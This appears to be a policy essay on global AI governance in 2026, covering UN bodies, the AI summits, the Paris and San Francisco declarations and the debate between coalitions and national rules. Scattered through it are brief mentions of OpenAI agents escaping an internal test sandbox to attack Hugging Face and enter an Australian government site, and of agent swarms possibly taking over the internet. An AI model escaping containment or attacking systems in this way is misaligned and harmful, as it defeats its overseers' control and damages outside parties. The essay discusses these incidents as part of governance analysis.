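The Global Dialogue brings governments, companies, researchers and campaigners together for two days a year. Its subjects include safety, human rights, open-source models and the gap between rich and poor countries. The governments of one developed and one developing country chair the meeting and write a summary. Because the summary is the chairs' own, states can't delay it by objecting to its wording, but it also doesn't commit them to anything.

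The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly voted to appoint the Panel. Guterres had chosen 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

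The United States objected to more than the individual members. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen them, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. She also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The Panel has no authority over anyone, so this second objection makes more sense as a warning about what the Panel might lead to. Governments often cite a scientific body's findings when they want rules.

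El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. The Panel's first report was due there, less than five months after its members took office. In September the Panel produced a brief on AI agents and misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intended). The brief covered the attack on Hugging Face. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will oversee that meeting. The successor will also recommend the next Panel, because the current members' terms end in February 2029.

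The Assembly has also taken purely symbolic steps. On 31 August 2026 it adopted a resolution from Tajikistan that makes 31 August the International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, starting in 2027, according to International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution* (2026).

### How the Panel compares with the climate panel

Diplomats often compare the Scientific Panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Both review published research, and neither recommends policy. But governments have a much larger role in the IPCC.

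| | Scientific Panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Created by | The General Assembly, in 2025 | The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, in 1988 |
| Members | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | 195 governments; hundreds of volunteer scientists write the reports |
| Who picks the experts | The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them | Governments and observer organisations nominate them, and elected scientists choose |
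| Who approves the text | The Panel's own members | Governments approve the main summaries line by line |
| Pace | A report every year, plus briefs | A full assessment every five to eight years |

The line-by-line approval is slow, and governments sometimes use it to remove things they dislike. In 2014, when approving the summary of a report on reducing emissions, they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. But a government that has approved every sentence cannot easily dismiss the findings later. The IPCC's first report, published in 1990, contributed to the UN climate convention two years later.

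The AI Panel gives up that advantage for speed. It covered the Hugging Face attack about two months after it happened, which would have been impossible if 193 governments had had to agree on the wording. This is the right choice for a technology that changes so fast. However, any government can treat the findings as the opinion of 40 people, and the United States voted against appointing them.

The Panel therefore depends heavily on its reputation. At the appointment meeting, Britain sensibly urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Forty experts will not agree on how likely a loss of control is. A report with a clear majority view and a published dissent would be more useful to a government deciding what to do than one that hid the disagreement behind vague wording.

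Access to evidence is a harder problem. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but much of the best evidence on frontier AI is held by the companies, including failed safety tests, unreleased models and records of what agents did. The Assembly gave the Panel no right to demand it. The Panel could write about the Hugging Face incident because the victim, the developer and outside investigators had already published accounts. If a company contained a similar escape before it reached anyone else and told nobody, the Panel would have nothing to review.

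### China's position

China has backed the UN as the main venue for governing AI since Xi Jinping announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The document calls for AI that stays under human control, testing based on a system's level of risk, and a larger voice for developing countries. It supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also opposes technological monopolies, "exclusive groups", and unilateral coercive measures that obstruct other countries' AI development. China makes the same complaint about American limits on chip exports.

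Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, returned to this theme at the Security Council's September 2026 meeting. He said that rejecting global rules would help "some major powers" try to keep their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian report. He evidently meant the United States.

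In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. It would promote shared standards and help developing countries with technology. The proposal is slightly at odds with China's support for the UN, because China, as host, would have more influence over the new organisation than over the Assembly, and many Western governments would probably not join.

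China's critics suspect that it gives up little by supporting the UN, and they have a point, because the Assembly cannot bind China and China has a veto in the Council. As the country in second place in AI, China also has an obvious interest in rules against monopoly and against export controls. But the leading country's position is open to the same suspicion, since it has an obvious interest in having no rules. China co-sponsored the American resolution in 2024 and has publicly asked for human control and risk-based testing. Other governments could hold it to those statements by asking which Chinese models it would open to foreign testers, and on what terms.

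### What other governments want

Developing countries disagree about how to govern AI. Jahangir and Hendrix collected what governments outside the Western AI powers and China said about AI at the UN in September 2026. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI, which would bind the states that joined it. President Javier Milei of Argentina opposed regulating AI in advance and promised limited liability for companies that use AI agents. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

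Most of them were worried about falling behind. Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. South Africa and the Congo connected AI to the minerals they export, which give them bargaining power because data centres need metals. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia".

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier AI to a manageable pace, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Any slowdown carries this risk. If today's leading companies agreed to stop at their current level and governments then barred everyone else from reaching it, the agreement would make those companies look responsible while locking in their lead and leaving their customers without alternative suppliers.

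A slowdown could address Pakistan's concern if it restrained the leaders first. For example, governments could limit only models more capable than any now in use, leave countries free to build up to that level, and guarantee access to tested models for medicine or farming. But models at today's frontier can already help an attacker. If the safe level is below the current frontier, a fair rule would have to make the leaders give up capabilities they already have, which they would resist far more than a pause.

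### The vote of November 2026

Russia tested the Assembly's unity by submitting a draft resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue to the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every UN member. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. According to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, the draft has 13 paragraphs, including one requiring respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The draft also affirms the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI, opposes the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies, and asks for wider access for developing countries.

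The committee approved the draft on 24 November by 79 votes to 57. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to Nakanune's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026).

Sources differ on the number of abstentions. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gave 42, and *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats that number. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 and cites a UN press release. The figure of 47 is more likely because it brings the total to 183 delegations, the same number that voted on sand and dust storms in that round of decisions. The difference does not affect the result, since the Assembly does not count abstentions when it works out a majority.

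The United States opposed the draft, saying it favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy, probably the review of the Global Digital Compact due in 2027, before the real discussions had begun. Britain pointed out that the text lacked consensus. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft.

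Russia denied that the draft would duplicate existing work, and Chumakov accused Western countries of using pretexts to put off decisions on sharing technology. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in building AI and setting its rules. Western governments have an interest in the outcome, because a text against monopoly is partly aimed at American companies and US allies' access to them. But the procedural complaint was more than a pretext, since Mexico voted for the draft and still asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue.

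The Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) claims that the group represents two-thirds of the world's nations, or about 129 states. Even if all 79 votes for the draft came from that group, about 50 of its members did not support a text written largely around their own demands. Zambia, for example, abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the next Dialogue. Some governments may also have disliked Russia's sponsorship, or not wanted to choose between Moscow and Washington over a non-binding text.

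The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. The same 193 states vote there, so the result will probably be similar.

### Objections and replies

The Assembly can only make recommendations, and critics doubt that these will restrain a company with billions of dollars at stake. Supporters reply that recommendations sometimes become law. In December 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles for outer space, including one that barred countries from claiming territory there. Little more than three years later, governments signed the Outer Space Treaty, which made most of those principles binding on the countries that joined it.

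The space precedent is encouraging because it concerned a fast-moving technology at a time of intense rivalry, but it depended on the United States and the Soviet Union, by far the leading space powers, wanting the same thing. The Assembly's experience with nuclear testing shows that a majority can adopt a treaty over one state's objection but cannot make the main powers join. After India blocked a test ban in 1996 at a conference that worked by consensus, the Assembly adopted the treaty itself by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has never taken effect because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

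Critics also point out that the Assembly's main AI resolutions exclude military uses, so the Panel and the Dialogue may not examine them. Russia's draft excludes them too. The Assembly deals with military AI in separate resolutions, one of which passed its security committee by 166 votes to 5 in 2025, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The exclusion is a limited problem for frontier AI so far. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were a commercial company's product, and the Australian site was a health portal, so both cases are civilian. The problem will grow when an army trains or adapts a frontier model, because the Panel could then be barred from examining a system that it could examine if a company used it.

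The consensus of 2024 has collapsed, as critics complain, but AI is only part of a wider change. The Second Committee put 12 of its 13 texts to a recorded vote in the round that included Russia's draft. A United Nations voting record shows that a year earlier even a text on consumer product safety went to a vote, passing by 171 to 2 with 1 abstention. One or two governments now routinely refuse to let texts pass without a vote, which is weak evidence of what other governments think.

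The 57 votes against Russia's draft reflect a division over digital policy that is older than the draft. In 2024 the same committee rejected a European amendment to a text on information technology by 100 votes to 66 and an American one by 107 to 57, then approved the text without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*. The American amendment would have restored wording from the Global Digital Compact, which every government had accepted that September. States that couldn't agree to repeat that wording weeks later will struggle to write a treaty on frontier AI.

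The most serious problem is that the Assembly's majority may want something other than safety rules. Its members mostly ask for skills, computing power and affordable access. Those demands are reasonable, but meeting them all would not stop an AI agent from escaping its sandbox, and spreading capable models more widely could make misuse easier.

The best reply is that governments could trade one for the other, as they did to protect the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that developing countries wanted for refrigerators, and China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay poorer countries' costs of switching to alternatives. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Under a similar AI agreement, countries that secure their systems, ban misuse and report incidents could receive computing power and tested models. Someone would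 have to pay for this, though, and Zambia's complaint suggests that the UN has not yet secured even the money for travel and staff for a two-day meeting.

The Assembly already has a procedure that could put some pressure on the permanent members. Since April 2022, it has had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto in the Council. If the United States or China vetoed a resolution after a serious AI incident, any affected country could publicly ask for an explanation and propose an Assembly resolution, which no state can veto, though the Assembly could not overturn the Council veto.

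## The case for coalitions of willing states and summits

Supporters of coalition forums want to start with governments that already agree. A small group can settle on a common test for frontier models within months and let other countries adopt it later, while a body open to every state tends to move at the pace of its least willing members. World leaders promised to create the UN's Scientific Panel in September 2024, and its members took office 17 months later. According to Reporter.gr, Norway's prime minister secured Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's support for the Finnish-Norwegian Call within ten minutes.

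A coalition without objectors can write stricter rules, and outsiders may then follow them for their own reasons. If the members control something other countries need, such as a large market or a supply of chips, a country that ignores the rules risks losing access to it. Governments have spread rules on money laundering and nuclear exports in this way. This is a better argument for coalitions than quick agreement to a non-binding text, which doesn't prove much.

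### The AI summits

Four general AI summits took place between 2023 and early 2026, and a smaller meeting on safety followed in Paris in November 2026.

| Meeting | Main subject | Main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Ministers' statement by 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
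| Paris, February 2025 | Adoption and investment | Statement by about 60 countries | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Growth, jobs and public services | Declaration by more than 80 countries | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, November 2026 | Safety and security | Declaration by nine countries and nine companies | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The Bletchley Declaration said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit commissioned a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with several companies that public institutes should test new models before release. In Seoul, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks.

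France renamed the series the "AI Action Summit" when it hosted in February 2025. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, treats the new name as a move from safety to adoption. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, Olson complained that President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment. The summit's final statement commended the earlier summits for their role in safety cooperation but only noted the voluntary commitments launched there. It called for AI that was "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (quoted in DW, 2025), but did not say how anyone would test for this.

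The United States and Britain both declined to sign the communique. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain had nearly the opposite complaint. In The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, a spokesman said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address the harder questions of national security.

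The New Delhi summit focused even more on economics than earlier summits had. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026) presented the summit as a chance to create jobs and improve public services. Both the United States and China signed the declaration, which set no binding limits.

More governments signed the summit declarations as the reduced commitments made signing easier. The summits' most useful results were the testing arrangements and the companies' safety plans, which smaller groups produced alongside the main declarations. This supports the argument for coalitions, though it also suggests that a summit of a hundred countries is an inefficient way to convene ten.

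### Whether companies kept the Seoul commitments

Each company that signed in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to say what level of risk would be intolerable and how the company would keep its models below it. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

In March 2025, METR, a Californian research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Twenty had signed the commitments by then, so about 60 per cent had completed the easiest step, publishing a framework, roughly on time. Mistral AI, from the host country, was not among the twelve, and xAI had published only a draft. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise of openness by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March before publishing details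 of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

The promise not to build an unsafe model is almost impossible to judge from outside, because each company sets its own threshold and decides whether its models cross it. OpenAI had a published framework, but its agents still broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

Pre-release testing has been uneven as well. In September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute told members of parliament that neither it nor any other institute outside the United States had received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model before release, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic may not have made that choice alone. *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB* (Seers, 2026) reports that the US government had at one point restricted the company's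 Mythos model to American nationals. Even if a company promises access to foreign testers, its own government can overrule it.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about fifty participants, some by video, to discuss the safety of the most advanced models. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists the signatories. Nine countries signed: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

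The US Treasury secretary took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States did not sign the declaration. China was not on the French presidency's list of participants. Google, Meta and xAI, which had signed in Seoul, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The declaration's company signatories therefore cover less of the AI frontier than Seoul's did.

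The French presidency called the declaration the first to gather commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response. The Seoul commitments make that claim doubtful, though this time leaders and chief executives signed the same document.

Some of the promises are firm. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to install mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". This wording covers internal tests like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped. All the signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Governments commit to give whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks.

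The language on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could sign without changing anything. The declaration also promises strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which means little in a country whose authorities have set none.

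The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing information about them quickly, and they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A developer that learned its agent had entered a foreign government's website, as happened to Australia in June, would still have no deadline for telling that government. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no implementation timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to supervising models.

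The declaration is still more specific than anything the Security Council or the General Assembly has adopted on frontier AI, and it came less than seven weeks after the Council's September meeting. Britain, which had found the 2025 statement too vague, signed this one. The text is open to new signatories, so the next test is whether Google, Meta or a Chinese company joins.

### A second coalition, led by the United States

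Six days later the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement to protect the supply chains behind AI. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories promised to cooperate against theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect ports, energy and computer networks. All of them belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

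Britain and Japan therefore belong to both groups. The Paris group has promises about safety but few ways to press anyone to keep them. The American-led group has more influence over the supply of chips, but its declaration concerns security of supply, not how developers test or contain their models. If the members made safe development a condition of buying advanced chips, they would have a powerful way to enforce it. The reported terms of the San Francisco Declaration give no sign of such a condition. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

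### Carney's board and the Financial Stability Board

The heads of several AI companies met G7 leaders at Evian, France, on 17 June 2026. Sam Altman proposed an international forum to set testing standards and provide expert analysis of risks. Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, according to an OpenAI executive quoted in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026). Carney, who chaired that board from 2011 to 2018, has since proposed a "technology stability" board of his own.

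The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members are financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and its regional groups bring in about 70 more (FSB, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models*, 2026). It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its members agree on a policy, put it into their own law, and then review one another's progress in public.

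An AI version of the financial board might agree on how developers should isolate an agent during testing. Each member would write the rule into national law, and experts from other members would check whether its regulator enforced it. This would be quicker to set up than an inspectorate with its own treaty. But the financial board could rely on bank supervisors who already had legal powers over the banks. Many governments have no equivalent for AI, and a board of officials without legal powers over developers would mostly share information.

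The choice of members would matter just as much. PYMNTS reports that the company heads at Evian wanted an American-led coalition that excluded China. But China, Russia and the United States all belong to the Financial Stability Board. If Carney means his comparison to that body literally, his own board would include China and Russia, which a club of democracies would leave out.

American participation is also uncertain. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that the United States made clear at Evian that it opposed multilateral agreements that could weaken its industrial lead. Canada has been cautious too. Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that in September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, supported working with other countries on safety, but pointed to domestic legislation when a reporter asked whether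 Canada was leading that work. Carney was still pressing the case in November, and Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026) lists economic, biological and democratic dangers among his reasons.

The Financial Stability Board has begun to deal with part of the problem. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August 2026 that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate concern for the financial system. He also warned that many countries had no arrangements for managing the deployment of advanced models.

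### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

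ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reports that Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then applied at home. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026.

The G20's advantage is that it includes the United States, China, India and Russia. But it works by consensus, so Britain would give up much of the speed and freedom that make coalitions attractive. The timetable is also slow. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The period in which Dario Amodei estimates a swarm of agents might take over the internet ends two months earlier. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham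 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait for the summit before acting. He could reduce the delay by publishing the draft standards now and asking willing members to adopt them before Manchester. The summit could then be used to add countries to an existing arrangement.

### Work that coalitions have already done

In 2023 the G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It asks them to assess and reduce risks, protect their models from theft and share information about incidents. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, credit the G7 with getting leading companies to report on how they follow the code, but note that G7 leaders gave it little attention in 2025, when the summit's main AI statement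 was about prosperity. The G7 Research Group found that only about 17 per cent of that statement's commitments recognised any risk.

A year later, AI had its own session at Evian. The G7 Research Group attributes the change to two shocks: the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exposed weaknesses in governments' cyber security, and an American order restricting foreign access to the best US models. An informal group can drop a priority as quickly as it adopts one, which is a serious weakness in a body meant to supervise a technology for decades.

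The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union, has gone furthest in making law on AI. Its convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. Canada and Japan followed in 2025. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and it binds only those that ratify.

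That makes it stronger in form than any summit declaration, but it was written to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It leaves out national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and gives them some choice over how to apply the rules to private companies. It requires states to manage the risks that AI poses to people's rights, but gives little guidance on how to contain a frontier model.

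A network of government testing institutes does the most technical work. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists its members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later they dropped "safety" from the name, and Britain became coordinator. The members compare ways of measuring what models can do, and the Paris Declaration relies on the network to make results comparable. Because the network includes the United States, it may be the best place to write a common test, but it still depends on developers and governments for access, as the Mythos 5.1 case showed.

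### How two clubs got outsiders to comply

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. The Task Force writes standards, sends assessors to examine how countries apply them, and publishes lists of those that fall short. Banks then treat business with a listed country as riskier, so they ask more questions, charge more or refuse it altogether, and the country's government changes its laws to get off the list. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends similar pressure for AI, because standards would otherwise be optional.

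The method worked on countries outside the Task Force. In 2000 and 2001 the Task Force named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, including Russia. All had come off the list by October 2006, and Russia had become a member. The Task Force still has only about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. In 2005 the Security Council strongly urged every state to apply them. AI standards could plausibly follow the same route, with a small group writing the rules and the Council then endorsing them.

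This success came with considerable harm to outsiders. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the Task Force's "grey list", for countries under closer monitoring, reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Banks also dropped charities and money-transfer firms in poor countries because checking them cost more than their business brought in. Some governments used the rules on terrorist financing to harass organisations that criticised them. An AI blacklist could do similar harm if, for example, cloud companies stopped serving a whole country because its regulator was weak.

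The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's nuclear test of May 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed on conditions for nuclear exports and published them in 1978. Buyers had to accept international safeguards on what they bought. From 1992 the group generally required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. Buyers complied because they had few other suppliers, and some suppliers outside the group adopted its rules voluntarily. The Security Council later used the group's control lists in its sanctions on North Korea and Iran, which made parts of the lists binding in those cases.

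Many developing countries saw the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a cartel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a group they had not joined was adding conditions. In 2008, under strong American pressure, the group damaged its case by exempting India, which had never joined the treaty, from the full-safeguards rule. Pakistan asked for equal treatment and did not get it. China had agreed to supply Pakistan with a power reactor before joining the group in 2004, and has since built more there.

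The United States helped found both clubs, and each controlled something that outsiders could not easily get elsewhere. The nuclear group also included Washington's main Cold War rival from the start. These precedents give limited support to a coalition like the Paris group, which includes neither of the two leading AI powers. They also count against the company heads' proposal to exclude China, because China's nuclear trade with Pakistan shows how a capable supplier outside the club can weaken its rules.

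Advanced chips are the nearest AI equivalent to nuclear equipment, since few countries can make them or the machines that produce them. Controlling chips would do more to limit the training of new models than to prevent misuse of existing ones, because someone who steals a model needs far less computing power to run it than its developer needed to train it.

### Objections from those outside, and about those outside

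Critics say that the countries whose participation matters most can decline to take part. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of more than 80 participating countries endorsed non-binding principles, and neither the United States nor China did, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*. Officials there worried that they would fall behind if they restrained themselves and their rivals did not. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

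Supporters can point out that American companies signed the Paris Declaration even though their government did not, and that the companies' promises apply to laboratories in California that no signatory government can inspect. A coalition can also prepare rules for a time when a new administration or a worse incident changes American policy. These are decent reasons to begin, but a company that signed voluntarily can later stop complying, especially if Google or a Chinese competitor never signed.

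The resentment of excluded states is easier to reduce. Carney said before Evian that the G7 "no longer runs the world or pretends to", as CTV News' *Carney says G7 no longer runs the world or pretends to* reports, and France invited countries including Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration alongside much richer states. Invited guests still have much less influence than members who help draft the text, so a coalition could go further by publishing its membership conditions, admitting any country that meets them and paying for the experts that poorer members lack.

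### Many forums or one

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined whether AI needs one central institution in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They argue that with many forums, rules may conflict, powerful states and companies can shop for the weakest venue, and small governments lack the resources to attend them all. But they also warn that a single institution can be slow and brittle, and may have to weaken its rules to attract enough members. They conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

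The events of 2026 support much of the complaint. Within about five months, governments discussed AI safety at Evian, in the Global Dialogue, in the Security Council and in Paris. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) discusses other meetings from that summer, including the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit. A large foreign ministry can send different officials to each meeting, but Sierra Leone probably cannot. The companies that build the models can attend whichever meetings suit them.

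In a House of Lords exchange titled *Artificial Intelligence: Global Governance*, a British minister defended working through both multilateral forums and individual partners, saying it let Britain stay "agile and nimble" as the technology developed. This is reasonable while nobody knows which approach will work. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the separate efforts might eventually come together in UN processes open to all states.

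Duplication does the most harm in incident reporting, where the Paris signatories, Britain's G20 plan and Singapore's proposed pilot all aim for better systems. If each uses its own definition of an incident, a developer could have to fill in several sets of forms after a single escape. The network of testing institutes could draft a shared definition without waiting for governments to choose a main venue.

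## The case for national rules and direct talks between the United States and China

The US government wants each country to write its own AI rules and prefers to deal with other governments one at a time when a danger crosses borders. Other supporters of direct talks with China want international rules but think none will work until the two leading AI powers have agreed. Both camps can welcome the same summit, though only the second hopes it will lead to international rules.

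### The American position

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has made this case to the Security Council twice. According to the United Nations summary, he argued in September 2025 that broad overregulation encourages centralization, stifles innovation and makes governments more likely to use AI "for tyranny and conquest". Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that the United States preferred to work with like-minded nations.

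He returned for France's meeting on frontier AI in September 2026. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he told members, "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," and advised them to do the same for their own people. He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not turn into global governance. Anews reports that he said American safety measures left no reason to pause frontier development or constrain it with new global structures.

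The strongest part of this argument is accountability. American voters can replace a Congress that regulates AI badly, but they cannot replace the Security Council. However, Australians cannot vote for Congress, and an American company's agent entered their government's website. National elections give people no say over foreign rules, which may matter more to their safety than their own government's rules.

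President Trump argued more from the American lead. He told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and that he would not stifle the technology's growth. He mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all", though he said the government would monitor it and could use existing law-enforcement powers. A lead is a good reason not to slow down alone, but a weaker reason to refuse a limit that would slow China equally, since the United States would stay in front, provided that each side could check on the other.

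Supporters can also argue that global bodies lack the expertise to regulate AI, as the short-staffed expert group for Resolution 1540 suggests. American officials can at least talk to the main developers every day. Kratsios told the Council that his government had worked with frontier laboratories on testing, set up clearinghouses for fixing cyber vulnerabilities, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. None of these measures was a new law. Frudd (2026) notes in *Bessent* that Senator Mark Kelly's two June bills on human responsibility and skills in military AI had not passed by late November. The argument for leaving AI to elected legislatures would be more persuasive if Congress had done more to govern it.

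### Arguments from outside the administration

People who don't care whether the United States wins an AI race may still support national rules because they worry that authoritarian governments would shape a global system to suit themselves. The UN Convention against Cybercrime began as a Russian initiative, which the General Assembly approved in 2019 over Western opposition. Throughout the negotiations, human rights groups and technology companies warned that governments could use the treaty to pursue journalists and security researchers. Western states won some safeguards in the final text by taking part, but they spent years limiting the damage from a treaty they had not asked for. Governments could similarly use an AI treaty that banned "harmful" outputs to justify censorship.

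Governments might also lock in international rules too early. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, before anyone knows what harm it will do, and hard to change by the time they know. National rules let governments try different answers and copy the ones that work. If one country sets a bad threshold, its parliament can amend it, whereas changing a treaty can require the agreement of every government that joined. The objection is that these experiments are useful only if one country's failure does not harm the others, which would not be true of an engineered epidemic.

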